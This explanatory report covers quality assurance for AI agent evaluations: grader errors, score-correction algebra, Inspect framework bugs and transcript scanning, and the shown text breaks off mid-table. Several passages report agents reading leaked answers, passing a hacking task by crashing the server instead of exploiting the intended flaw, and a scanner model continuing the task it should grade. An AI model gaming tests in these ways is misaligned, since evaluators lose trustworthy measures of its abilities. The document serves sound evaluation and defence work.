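# Quality assurance for AI evaluation harnesses and agent task suites

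## What are an evaluation harness and a task suite, and how can they go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or browse the web, reading each result before it acts again. AI companies and government institutes measure what an agent can do by running it on a set of tasks called a task suite. Each task has an instruction, an environment to work in, a grader, and limits on resources such as time and memory. The grader determines whether an attempt passes, and may be a set of automated tests, a rule for matching answers, or a second model acting as judge. Many tasks also include a reference solution, a known correct answer that shows the task can be passed. The evaluation harness is the software that sets up each task, runs the agent on it, grades the result and records what happened. It usually produces a single score, the share of tasks passed.

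That number informs decisions about which models to release and how to safeguard them, so an error in it matters outside the laboratory. Errors are common enough that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a widely used suite of command-line tasks, describe benchmarks as "complex simulations that contain bugs". Quality assurance for evaluations means finding those bugs before someone relies on the score.

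The scaffold is the software between the evaluation harness and the model, and it gives the model its tools and the loop in which it acts. Its name causes a lot of confusion, because some authors call it the "agent harness" and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls it simply the harness. The evaluation harness is part of the test, while the scaffold is tested together with the model, which is why Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page reports scores for pairs of model and scaffold and not for models alone.

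### One task from start to finish

Suppose an agent receives a web server's log and has to write a script that calculates what percentage of requests failed. This task is invented, but the faults below come from real suites.

A task's instruction typically goes wrong by omitting a requirement that the grader checks. For example, if the tests look for a script at a file path that the instruction doesn't specify, an agent that saves its script elsewhere will fail even if the script is correct. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found this defect.

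Next, the evaluation harness starts a container, an isolated computing environment that holds the log file and the software the agent will need. The environment may lack something the task requires. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a desktop task that called for the battery percentage of a virtual machine whose battery folder was empty. Leftover files can also reveal the answer. Staff at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered that agents had found the answer to a hacking puzzle in a configuration file inside the environment.

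The agent acts on the container through tools, here a command line and perhaps a web search. Any tool that reaches the outside world depends on services the evaluator does not control. In one attempt that Dong and colleagues examined, an agent looking for a restaurant got an error from one search engine, and another then showed it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out.

The scaffold then sends the instruction to the model. The model replies with a command, and the scaffold runs it in the container, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back. This repeats until the model stops or reaches a limit. A scaffold that allows too few kinds of action, or garbles the output, will lower the score of a model that could have done the task. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a suite about reproducing scientific results. It scored 95% after a researcher at Anthropic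 corrected several grading and task faults and switched to a less restrictive scaffold. Because the 95% reflects both changes, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the scaffold.

Limits on time, tokens and memory apply throughout. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that its setup killed any container the moment it exceeded the memory specified in the task, and that up to 6% of tasks failed from container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic then reran the suite under six resource settings. Between the strictest and the most generous, container errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5% and the score rose by 6 percentage points. Up to three times the specified resources, errors fell sharply but the score stayed within noise, because most of the agents that crashed had not been on course to succeed. Beyond that point,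 the extra memory let agents try methods that need more of it, which makes it a somewhat different test. The number of faults therefore does not translate directly into a change in score.

When the agent stops, the grader runs. If the expected answer is 3.2741 and the agent's script prints 3.27, a strict comparison marks the answer wrong. CORE-Bench had a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The grader is also a program, so it can break. *VerifierBench* (2026) therefore allows three results: a valid pass, a valid fail and no valid decision. It also notes that a grader looks like it is working if it catches its own crash and returns "fail".

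During each attempt, the evaluation harness records a transcript, which should include all instructions, model messages, tool calls and outputs. Transcripts typically go wrong by leaving something out. If the screenshots or the tool's replies are missing, nobody can later work out why an attempt failed.

Finally, the aggregate score can mislead because of how results are counted. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and crashes on 10. Its score is 50% if crashes count as failures, but 56% if they are excluded as missing data. Both conventions exist, and *Handling Errors*, part of the manual for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework Inspect, describes a setting that chooses between them. Scores also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, collected 60,000 attempts on a suite of software repair tasks and found that a single-run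 score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was selected. Averaging repeated runs reduces this variation but doesn't correct for a faulty task, because the fault is present in every run.

### Two conditions and two errors

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, reduce all this to two conditions, on which they also built a checklist. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. Put end to end, they form a chain:

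agent has the ability ⇔ agent completes the task ⇔ grader reports success

Each double arrow contains two claims, and either can fail on its own. An agent with the ability may be unable to complete the task, as with the missing battery, and an agent without it may succeed by a shortcut, such as reading an answer left in a file. The grader may also reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. These four failures produce two kinds of wrong score: a wrong rejection, where an agent that deserved to pass fails, and a wrong acceptance, where an agent passes without earning it. The score alone doesn't show which failure caused the error.

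The shortcut cases are easy to mistake for grader errors. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service suite, some requests are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right response is to change nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that a do-nothing agent, a trivial program that returns an empty answer and so also changes nothing, passed 38% of the tasks. The grader was correct about the final state of the booking system, but passing did not show whether the agent understood the ticket rules.

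Papers use conflicting names for the two errors. Dong and colleagues call a correct solution that the grader rejects a "false negative", while *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering suite, calls it a "false positive" because it treats an error as the thing being detected. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using "over-rejection" and "over-acceptance". Anyone comparing error rates across papers has to check which convention each paper uses.

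### What the errors do to a score

The effect on a score takes only a line of algebra. Let a share *u* of the tasks reject every solution and a share *s* accept anything at all. The remaining 1 − *u* − *s* work properly. An agent whose true success rate is *p* passes a fraction *p* of the working tasks, none of the first kind and all of the second, so

score = (1 − *u* − *s*)*p* + *s*

With *u* = 0.10, *s* = 0.05 and *p* = 0.60, the score is 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.56. A perfect agent gets 0.90, and an agent that can do nothing gets 0.05.

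| True success rate | Score | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.05 | +0.05 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | +0.02 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | −0.04 |
| 0.80 | 0.73 | −0.07 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |

Subtracting *p* from the score gives the error, *s* − (*u* + *s*)*p*, which is zero when *p* = *s*/(*u* + *s*), or one third in this example. The same suite therefore overstates every agent whose true rate is below one third and understates every agent above it. It also shrinks the differences between agents, so two agents whose true rates differ by 10 points end up 8.5 points apart. This matters because neighbours on a leaderboard are often only a few points apart.

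Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same equation for a model acting as judge, with *u* as the chance that it rejects a correct response and *s* as the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. For a judge that wrongly rejects 10% and wrongly accepts 30%, the crossing point sits at 0.75, so most agents would look better than they are. They also run the equation backwards to recover the true rate, a correction they credit to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

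*p* = (score − *s*) / (1 − *u* − *s*)

It returns 0.60 for the score of 0.56. Using it requires knowing *u* and *s*, and finding them means checking verdicts against the judgement of people who can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

The formula relies on the assumption that faulty tasks are otherwise typical, so the agent would have succeeded on them at its usual rate. If it would not, the error becomes *s*(1 − *p*ₛ) − *u* *p*ᵤ, where *p*ₛ and *p*ᵤ are the agent's true success rates on the tasks that accept anything and on those that reject everything. If the tasks that reject everything are hard, a weak agent that would have solved a fifth of them loses 2 points, and a strong agent that would have solved nine tenths loses 9.

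Real suites do seem to depart from the assumption in this way. Buchanan and colleagues repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and 19 of those 28 were hard. They ran 19 agents on both versions. The two weakest agents lost accuracy after the repairs, and a line fitted to the before-and-after scores has a slope of 1.04, so the gaps between agents widened slightly. This matches the direction expected from the algebra, but the support is weak because some of the repairs also changed resource limits or made a task stricter.

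The formula's second simplification is that every agent meets the same faults, so a bad suite narrows the gaps between agents' scores but never changes their order (as long as *u* + *s* stays below 1). In practice a fault may affect one agent and not another. Anthropic found that on a statistics task in Terminal-Bench, some models start by installing large software packages and, under tight limits, run out of memory before writing any of the solution, while others write the mathematics from scratch and are unaffected by the limit. In some tasks from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, the instructions were to reach a stated score but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

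### Why the direction matters in a safety test

Scoring errors matter more in safety tests than in ordinary product comparisons. A safety test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system, and the two kinds of error have different consequences. A broken task can hide a dangerous ability. For example, a developer might promise stronger safeguards once an agent solves half of a hacking suite. If a fifth of the tasks reject every solution, an agent with a true success rate of 0.60 scores 0.48, and the safeguards stay off. Refusals have a similar effect, because a model that declines a hacking task gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a case study of 6,390 test transcripts, lists refusals and tool faults among its quality problems.

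A grader that passes runs it should fail can make an agent seem to have an ability it lacks. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman report on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where an agent must exploit a particular known vulnerability and the grader checks for the effect on the target server. In at least 4.8% of the transcripts, an agent passed by taking the server down with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the vulnerability. Spurious passes distort the score most when the agent can solve few of the tasks. In the suite with *u* = 0.10 and *s* = 0.05, an agent that can truly solve 2% of tasks scores close to 7%, and nearly three quarters of its passes are spurious.

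Which error is worse depends on what the score is for. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* treats wrong acceptance as more harmful when a grader supplies training rewards, since the model may learn to produce the bad outputs that were rewarded. The paper does not measure this effect. When a low score is used as evidence that a model is safe to release, wrong rejection is worse because it can let a dangerous model through. It is also less likely to be noticed, because nobody is surprised when an agent fails a hard task.

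### Telling a faulty suite from a failing agent

A recorded failure can be the fault of the agent or of the suite. To estimate how often the suite is at fault, Dong and colleagues took 150 attempts that five suites of web and desktop tasks had marked as failures and sorted them by cause. In 122 the agent had really failed. In 16 it had done the task but the grader rejected the result, in 7 the task was broken, and in 5 the evidence was inconclusive. The suite was therefore at fault in 23 of the 150, or 15.3%, with a 95% interval from 10.4% to 22.0%. The rate varied from none of 24 attempts in one suite to 5 of 23 in two others. Two AI models labelled all 150 attempts, and people reviewed 104 of them, including every one on which the models disagreed. The other 46 labels rest only on the models' agreement.

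The 15.3% is a share of failures, so it cannot be used as *u* in the formula. For an agent that fails 40% of its attempts, it would be about 6% of all attempts. The study also provides no estimate of *s*, because it sampled no passes. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a suite of physics research tasks, reports a share of all attempts, which is more useful. The task writers and a second set of reviewers checked the failures and found that 9 of 168 attempts, or about 5%, had been wrongly marked as failures.

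Some patterns in the results can suggest a problem with the suite before anyone reads an attempt in full. According to Anthropic, when current frontier models fail a task on every one of many attempts, it is most often a sign that the task is broken. Zhu and colleagues suggest looking for agents that keep failing easy tasks or that succeed only on difficult ones. The easy tasks may be impossible as built, and the difficult ones may contain a shortcut.

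When an attempt runs out of time, it is harder to tell whether the agent or the suite is at fault. Buchanan and colleagues found that over half of the failed attempts on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended at the time limit, and that a longer limit closed most of a 20-point gap between two scaffolds running GPT-5.4. Whether slowness counts as a failure depends on what the suite is supposed to measure. They blamed the suite only when the reference solution and the grader could not run comfortably within the limits. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench later allowed eight hours for every task in version 4.0, and frontier models then rarely or never ran out of time.

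Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was implemented. On that definition, every pass gained by cheating exposes a fault in the suite, even if the agent's conduct is also to blame, and an evaluator can close the gap without first deciding what the model intended.

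## What does a shared framework such as Inspect check, and what does it leave to the evaluator?

Every team that runs agents on a task suite needs an evaluation harness. If each team writes its own, each makes its own mistakes, and few outsiders read the code. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* says a shared library was opened in 2024 because evaluations were held within separate organisations, which duplicated work and left the evaluations without peer review. The library runs on Inspect, an open-source harness that the UK AI Security Institute had released that May.

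### How Inspect divides up an evaluation

An evaluation in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* has three main parts. The dataset is a table in which each row pairs an input with a target, which is either the right answer or guidance for grading. The solver produces the answer, either through a single call to the model or through a full scaffold that uses tools over many turns. The scorer is Inspect's name for the grader. Confusingly, Inspect calls all three together a "task" and each row a "sample".

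Agents also need tools and a sandbox. Tools are Python functions that the model can call, and Inspect supplies standard ones for running code, editing text, browsing the web and operating a desktop. The sandbox is the container the agent works in. For the web-server task described earlier, the dataset row would hold the instruction and the correct percentage, the sandbox would hold the log file, and the scorer would compare the agent's percentage with the target. Inspect lets an evaluator change one part and keep the rest, for example by connecting a scaffold built elsewhere or putting a person in the agent's place to get a human baseline.

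Inspect's log holds the messages, tool calls, scores and errors for each sample, along with the versions of the evaluation and the installed packages. Since October 2026 it has also kept the model provider's identifier for each request, which helps in tracing a bad response to its source. The scorer can run separately on a saved log, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Workflow* explains, so a developer can work on a grader without paying for the model's answers again.

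The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* sorts failures by whose output went wrong. A model that ignores the requested answer format gets a zero, and the zero counts. If a judging model replies with something that contains no verdict, the sample goes unscored and drops out of the average. If the scoring code crashes, Inspect records an error. Suppose a run has one right answer, one wrong answer, one scoring crash and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports an accuracy of 1/2, because only two samples produced a verdict on the model. (This assumes the evaluator has told Inspect to continue after errors, since by default it aborts the run at the first one.)

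The summary figures can still hide problems. If an agent attempts a sample twice, with one attempt correct and the other unscored, the default average is 1.0 and the summary counts no unscored samples. Inspect also has a "no answer" label that covers detected refusals, but default averaging turns it into an ordinary zero. To find out how many zeros on a hacking suite were refusals, an evaluator has to check the individual attempts.

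### Faults that shared code removes, and faults that pass through it

When the maintainers of a shared framework fix a fault, everyone who upgrades gets the repair. The UK AI Security Institute's *Changelog* for October 2026 lists several such repairs. Until version 0.3.284, if an agent operating a desktop tried to click outside the screen, Inspect would click at the edge instead of returning an error. Version 0.3.283 fixed the delivery of tool errors to models served by Groq and Mistral. Other repairs fixed logging faults that could make a truncated log look like an empty one, or change a logged message if the agent later edited it. A team with private code would have had to find each of these faults itself, and most of them don't cause a crash that would draw attention.

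Inspect can also reject some malformed data. Its scorer for mathematics raises an error when it can't parse any of the reference answers, and its multiple-choice scorer does the same for a question with no options. These checks confirm that there is an answer key, but not that the key is right, because Inspect has no other source for the answer. If the key has 4.2 where the correct answer is 2.4, Inspect will mark every agent that answers 2.4 wrong and log that result.

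The framework also doesn't catch an unfair grading rule. The CORE-Bench grader that rejected "96.12" did what its author had programmed it to do. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends stripping stray spaces and considering format differences before comparing answers, unless the task needs an exact match. Someone who knows the subject should decide how many decimal places earn credit.

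An evaluation harness also has no error to report when the test environment leaks solutions, because nothing crashes. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes IQuest-Coder, a 40-billion-parameter model that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench, a suite of real bugs from open-source projects. A developer known as Xeophon found that the test environment apparently contained each project's full version history, including later changes, and that the model had read existing solutions there.

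### How Inspect Evals reviews an evaluation

Inspect Evals, the library that Allaire announced, had more than 90 ready-made evaluations by September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute built it with the Vector Institute and Arcadia Impact, which maintains it. Contributors usually reimplement an evaluation from a published paper, so much of the quality process checks whether the new version behaves like the original.

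*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how this worked for groups of volunteers on a five-week schedule. Before writing code, a volunteer wrote a development plan covering the evaluation's scope, method, scoring and verification, which a project manager and a peer reviewed. Volunteers then worked in pairs and ran each other's evaluations on part of the data. Automated unit tests covered custom tools and scorers, and people checked by hand that the evaluation ran from start to finish. Reviewers also read logs to confirm that a frontier model or a person could complete the samples, which was meant to catch broken tools and reward hacking.

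The most direct check compared results with published scores. Contributors ran a frontier model and expected a result within 5% of the reference implementation. They had to explain larger gaps, which were fairly common because papers often leave out settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is. To save money, contributors often ran only a random subset, capped at $100 or 10–20% of the data.

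A subset that small makes the comparison weak. For a 200-question suite on which the model's published score is 70%, a fifth is 40 questions, which gives a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If the 5% means percentage points, a faithful version would miss the target by chance nearly half the time, while a scoring bug that shifts the score by 3 points could easily stay within it. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that subsets add noise and can miss rare but important cases. For agent suites, where a model may not complete any of the sampled tasks, they had contributors read the logs for obvious, fixable causes of failure.

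Even a comparison on the full data can only show that two implementations agree. If the original has a wrong answer key, a faithful copy has it too, and the matching scores look like evidence that both are correct. Comparing individual tasks at least reveals errors that cancel out in an average. Inspect Evals' *SWE-bench Verified* page explains how to download task-by-task results from the official leaderboard for this comparison.

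Inspect Evals later gathered its requirements into an *Evaluation Checklist*. Its validity checks covered whether the name fits what the evaluation measures and whether the dataset and scoring are valid. A submission had to include a written report on those three points, a code review summary and an analysis of transcripts for each model tested. When a test run had more than 100 samples, the contributor could analyse a random 100.

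AI coding agents can do much of this work. Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md* contains step-by-step instructions for them, including how to run Inspect Scout, a tool that searches transcripts for outside failures, formatting errors, reward hacking and refusals. Under these instructions, an error rate of 10% or less is good and 5% or less is ideal. The 10% threshold is loose, because an agent with a true success rate of 0.60 would score 0.54 if the scorer wrongly rejected every solution on 10% of samples.

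The same instructions limit the trial run to the full dataset or $5 of computing per model, whichever is cheaper, and set a minimum of 20 samples. The models used should be able to show whether the evaluation replicates the original paper, with three named frontier models as a fallback. The Inspect Evals page for *GPQA*, a set of graduate-level science questions, has results for those three fallback models: 65.2% for GPT-5.1, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. Its notes compare these results with a human expert baseline of 69.7%, but not with any published model score. The results therefore show that the evaluation runs and distinguishes between models, but they give little evidence that its scores match those obtained elsewhere.

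An AI system reviews each proposed code change before a human does. It compares the changed code with the checklist but does not run the evaluation, and *AGENTS.md* lists "whether the evaluation actually works" among the things this review does not check.

Much of the process described above is now voluntary for new evaluations. According to Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, the library no longer accepts code for them. Authors instead keep the code themselves and add an entry to a register. The library still accepts fixes and updates to the evaluations it already holds, and these need tests, a trial on a few samples and human review. The checklist has moved to a template for authors, who can use it for self-review, but the library no longer enforces it. The template's automated checks cover formatting and type errors but don't run an author's unit tests unless the author adds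 that step.

The library has been short of staff for review. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, reports that the maintainers had asked for the equivalent of three full-time staff and received 1.2. They had also collected detailed feedback from six people at the UK AI Security Institute and two at CAISI. The feedback described users repeating quality checks themselves because they did not trust the implementations, and silent failures such as undetected reward hacking and badly configured tools. The maintainers had a reason to stress problems because they were seeking money, but the problems were in their own product. Donors covered the $50,000 they requested.

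### Scoring bugs in the shared code

Inspect's own release notes contain the clearest records of scoring faults. Until version 0.3.277, released on 6 October 2026, two of its built-in text scorers gave a perfect score whenever cleaning up the target for comparison left an empty string. Samples with such targets are like the accept-anything tasks in the formula for score errors. In a set of 198 questions, each one would raise the score of a model that should have failed it by up to half a percentage point.

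A bug in how Inspect handled multiple-choice questions could raise or lower scores. A blank option shifted the answer letters, so the key could point to the wrong answer. Version 0.3.287, released on 31 October, rejects blank options. Another bug, in how Inspect ran models through Hugging Face's software, was more serious for comparisons. When requests for different models or settings arrived at the same time, Inspect used the first request's model and settings for all of them. An evaluator testing two models side by side could have credited one with the other's answers.

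Older Inspect release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, describe a scorer that failed to recognise numbers containing a full stop. They also record that Inspect began marking a multiple-choice reply as incorrect when it could find no answer in it, instead of raising an error. According to the notes, Llama 3 and 3.1 models were especially prone to such replies. Because errors can be left out of the average while wrong answers count, such a change can lower the scores of one family of models without affecting others.

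These entries leave out how many evaluations each bug affected, how far any score moved and whether a reviewer or a user found the bug. The same details are missing for a fix in vitals, tidyverse's evaluation package for R, which uses Inspect's log viewer. That bug had inflated accuracy scores when answers could earn partial credit. At least one entry in Inspect's changelog, for version 0.3.278, does include a warning that baselines for affected evaluations may shift on a rerun, because that version stopped moving a prompt's text behind its images.

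Inspect also changes quickly. The UK AI Security Institute published eleven versions between 6 and 31 October 2026, so two teams that installed it a few weeks apart may have run noticeably different code.

### How much the setup moves a score

Even when the code is correct, the evaluator must still choose many settings. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares how four public code libraries run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions and one of the simplest kinds of evaluation. Each library uses a different prompt wording. The default temperature is 0.0 in EleutherAI's library (for models reached over the internet), 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and Groq's openbench, and 1.0 in the code that OpenAI published with its open model gpt-oss.

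Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, and the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch AI found that this spread was not statistically significant for a question set this small, and that scores varied about as much when it repeated a single implementation. It also found that the scores developers publish for GPQA Diamond match independent runs. For current reasoning models on simple question sets, prompts and temperatures seem to matter little.

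Scaffolds matter much more. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task selection from SWE-bench, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Epoch AI considers the scaffold the most influential choice in the benchmark setup, but sees no single right one. A standard scaffold suits comparisons between models, while measuring the best a model can do calls for a leading commercial product, which is harder to reproduce. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly when it upgraded its own scaffold, environments and token limits together in February 2026, and that it had to test key models again.

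The company serving the model can matter as much. Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond on the same open models through several providers, holding everything else constant. For GLM-4.6, a new model at the time, the best providers reached around 80% and the worst stayed below 40%, according to The Decoder. Some providers refused requests because of rate limits, while others returned empty answers or cut them off below the length they advertised. When requests went through the intermediary OpenRouter, Amazon Bedrock did not receive the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so all three levels performed the same.

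These gaps partly reflect how Epoch AI counted errors. It retried each failed request up to three times, then scored it as a wrong answer. It adopted this rule to compare providers and does not use it for its public leaderboard. Excluding errors, as Inspect does by default when a run continues, would remove the refused requests from the average but not the empty answers. Inspect's text scorers mark an empty reply as incorrect, on the assumption that the model produced nothing. They also attach the reason "no response", and a cluster of those labels is a good sign that the evaluator should check the provider before attributing the failures to the model.

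Connecting to a model through a general-purpose interface can also lower its score. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, reported a 23-percentage-point difference on τ-bench between its own interface and the common one modelled on OpenAI's. Frameworks such as Inspect offer one interface to every provider, which saves a lot of work, but Epoch AI points out that any such layer may introduce new bugs.

### One framework or several

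Comparability is the strongest argument for a common framework. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* documents how AI companies change their methods from one release to the next. Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 attempts on GPQA, and OpenAI cut the number of attempts in a majority vote on a mathematics test from 64 to 8 between two models. A shared implementation with recorded settings would make such changes visible. It would not prevent them, because evaluators using Inspect still choose the scaffold and the provider, which have the largest effects in Epoch AI's study.

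Some evidence also supports the argument that shared code benefits from many reviewers. A software engineer at the UK AI Security Institute said that bug reports from users of Inspect Evals had guided the development of Inspect itself. But wide use also spreads mistakes, a risk that Abbas and colleagues acknowledge for their own library. Epoch AI built its GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 evaluations on Inspect Evals with light modifications, and CAISI based its version of Cybench, a hacking suite, on the library's code. Arcadia Impact reports that a new major version of Hugging Face's software broke some evaluations completely, and that other dependency conflicts changed how evaluations behaved without anyone noticing. The Hugging Face mix-up and the empty-target bug could have affected any user who relied on those features. None of these sources identifies a published score that a shared bug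 made wrong, though a bug that raises no error could easily go unrecorded.

When two teams write an evaluation separately and get the same score, each result supports the other. Shared code also weakens this check, because a bug in a scorer that both teams use gives them the same wrong score. Their agreement is then no evidence that the scorer is correct. An evaluator who uses a shared framework can restore some independence by grading a sample of attempts with separately written code or by hand.

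If a scorer has a bug, an evaluator can fix it and rescore the answers saved in the logs. If the bug changed what the model saw, for example by withholding a tool's error message or reordering the prompt, the saved answers are affected too, and the evaluator has to run the model again.

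## What does reading transcripts reveal that a score hides?

A score doesn't show why an agent failed or how it passed. The transcript often does, but some transcripts are far too long for a person to read. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) puts the length of some recent runs at 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task. Evaluators therefore read a sample, search the rest by machine, and have to estimate how much both methods miss.

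### Refusals that looked like failures

The case study of 6,390 transcripts mentioned earlier came from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in October 2025. UK AISI had run nine models from two developers on 71 private hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each. The agent had to find a secret string, called a flag, and submit it through a special tool, with no limit on submissions. An attempt ended when the agent submitted the right flag, filled the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) or used 2.5 million tokens. If the model replied without calling a tool, the scaffold sent a message telling it to continue.

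The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, two to four times the share that models from early 2024 solved. These scores suggested steady progress. UK AISI then checked the transcripts in three steps.

Staff first read a sample of failed attempts from ten tasks. Models B4 and B5 refused some tasks outright. Models A1, B2 and B3 made a first attempt and then gave up, for example by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. Model B1 got stuck repeating the same tool calls.

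The second step was to measure the length and composition of the transcripts, which needs only simple counting. Most transcripts had between 100 and 800 messages, and those with fewer than 100 tended to be successes. About 30% of B4's transripts had roughly 800 messages, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent the apology through the flag-submission tool. The scaffold treated it as a wrong flag and prompted the model again, which led to another apology. B4 called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt.

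Counts taken from the transcripts revealed other problems. Models B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, so prompts to continue filled up their context windows. Two models from developer A hardly used their reasoning mode, although UK AISI had set it to "high". The counts also served as a rough check on the passes. A transcript with fewer than two messages from the model would have suggested a lucky guess or a broken grader, but there were none.

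In the third step, staff searched the transcripts for particular phrases and ran scanners. One standard refusal phrase appeared in 30% of B4's transcripts and 10% of B5's, and 31% of B5's contained a warning about the developer's usage policy. The scanners used GPT-4.1 to read one message at a time and decide whether it contained a given statement, such as a claim that the task was unsolvable. UK AISI found this more reliable than giving it whole transcripts. On tasks they did not solve, B1, B2 and B3 declared defeat, asked for more information or gave the user instructions in 20–60% of their messages. Scanning ten failed attempts from each of the nine models cost about £30 per scanner.

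B4 had therefore refused in at least 30% of its attempts, and UK AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had not tried. The effect of the refusals on the score depends on how they were spread across tasks, because a task counted as solved if any of the ten attempts succeeded. Suppose a model succeeds in one of every five attempts when it tries a task. Its probability of solving the task at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. If it refuses a random 30% of attempts, its success rate per attempt falls to 0.14 and the probability falls to 1 − 0.86¹⁰ = 0.78. If it refuses every attempt at 30% of the tasks, it solves 0.7 × 0.89 = 0.62 of the suite. B4 looks closer to the second pattern, because in a sample of ten tasks that no model solved, it barely used the command line or Python on seven, though this sample had only one attempt per task. UK AISI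 did not rerun B4 with the refusals fixed, so nobody knows how many more tasks it would have solved.

UK AISI lists several limits of its study. The readers had no fixed protocol, so their reading couldn't show how common each problem was. The scanners covered only some transcripts, processed each message without its context, and had no access to tool calls or the models' separate reasoning. Staff spot-checked the scanners' labels but didn't measure their error rate. The data also doesn't show which problems a different prompt or scaffold would have fixed. UK AISI's short summary, *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, mentions an agent that refused in 10% of attempts but leaves out B4's 30%, so the full study is the better source for refusal rates.

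### Building a scanner and checking it

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure for this kind of investigation in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*. Their group includes staff from UK AISI, CAISI and METR, and their examples use Inspect Scout, which UK AISI built with the company Meridian Labs. According to UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, Scout has ready-made scanners for refusals, signs that a model has recognised a test, and calls to missing commands.

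The procedure starts with a question, such as whether an evaluation worked as intended. The evaluator gathers the logs in a database, removes incomplete runs and reads a selection. Dubois and colleagues recommend including failures, passes (especially those that took suspiciously few steps) and attempts that hit a limit. From this reading, the evaluator identifies a feature to look for and defines it precisely enough for a scanner to detect. A scanner can be a keyword search or a model with written grading instructions. The evaluator then labels a sample of transcripts by hand, compares those labels with the scanner's, and revises the instructions where the two differ.

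Their running example began with unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, the hacking suite. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found agents that had called a step "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found some of these refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. The researchers then gave a scanner model four labels: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. In early trials, the scanner sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so they had to clarify its prompt.

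To validate a scanner, an evaluator measures its precision (the share of flagged transcripts that contain the feature) and its sensitivity (the share of transcripts with the feature that it flags). The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity). It is 1 for a perfect scanner and low if either measure is low. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 of 0.998 for detecting refusals in 400 samples, and 99.0% accuracy when all four labels had to match.

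That result is less solid than it looks. One researcher did all the labelling, on the grounds that refusal is relatively objective. The paper names both GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 as the scanner model. It also describes the 400-transcript validation set as 25% of the dataset, but 25% of the 1,247 transcripts in its database would be about 312. After seeing the validation results, the researchers widened "indirect refusal" to include agents that abandon a task by claiming it can't be solved, then tested the new version on the same validation set. A fresh set of labels would have been a fairer test. The wider definition could also count inability as refusal, because an agent that wrongly believes a task is impossible may lack the skill to do it.

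*Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026), which uses Scout to find answers that don't match the model's written reasoning, tried three scanner models and reports that the choice of scanner model mattered. Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever its model changes.

### How scanners do on unfamiliar suites

Mohl and colleagues tested Scout scanners on faults that are harder to spot than refusals: answers the agent shouldn't have had access to, broken tools, tasks an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. They developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, froze them, and then compared their results with human labels on another set, which included suites that weren't in the first. They ran the scanners with both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same instructions.

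| Fault | Scanner model | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
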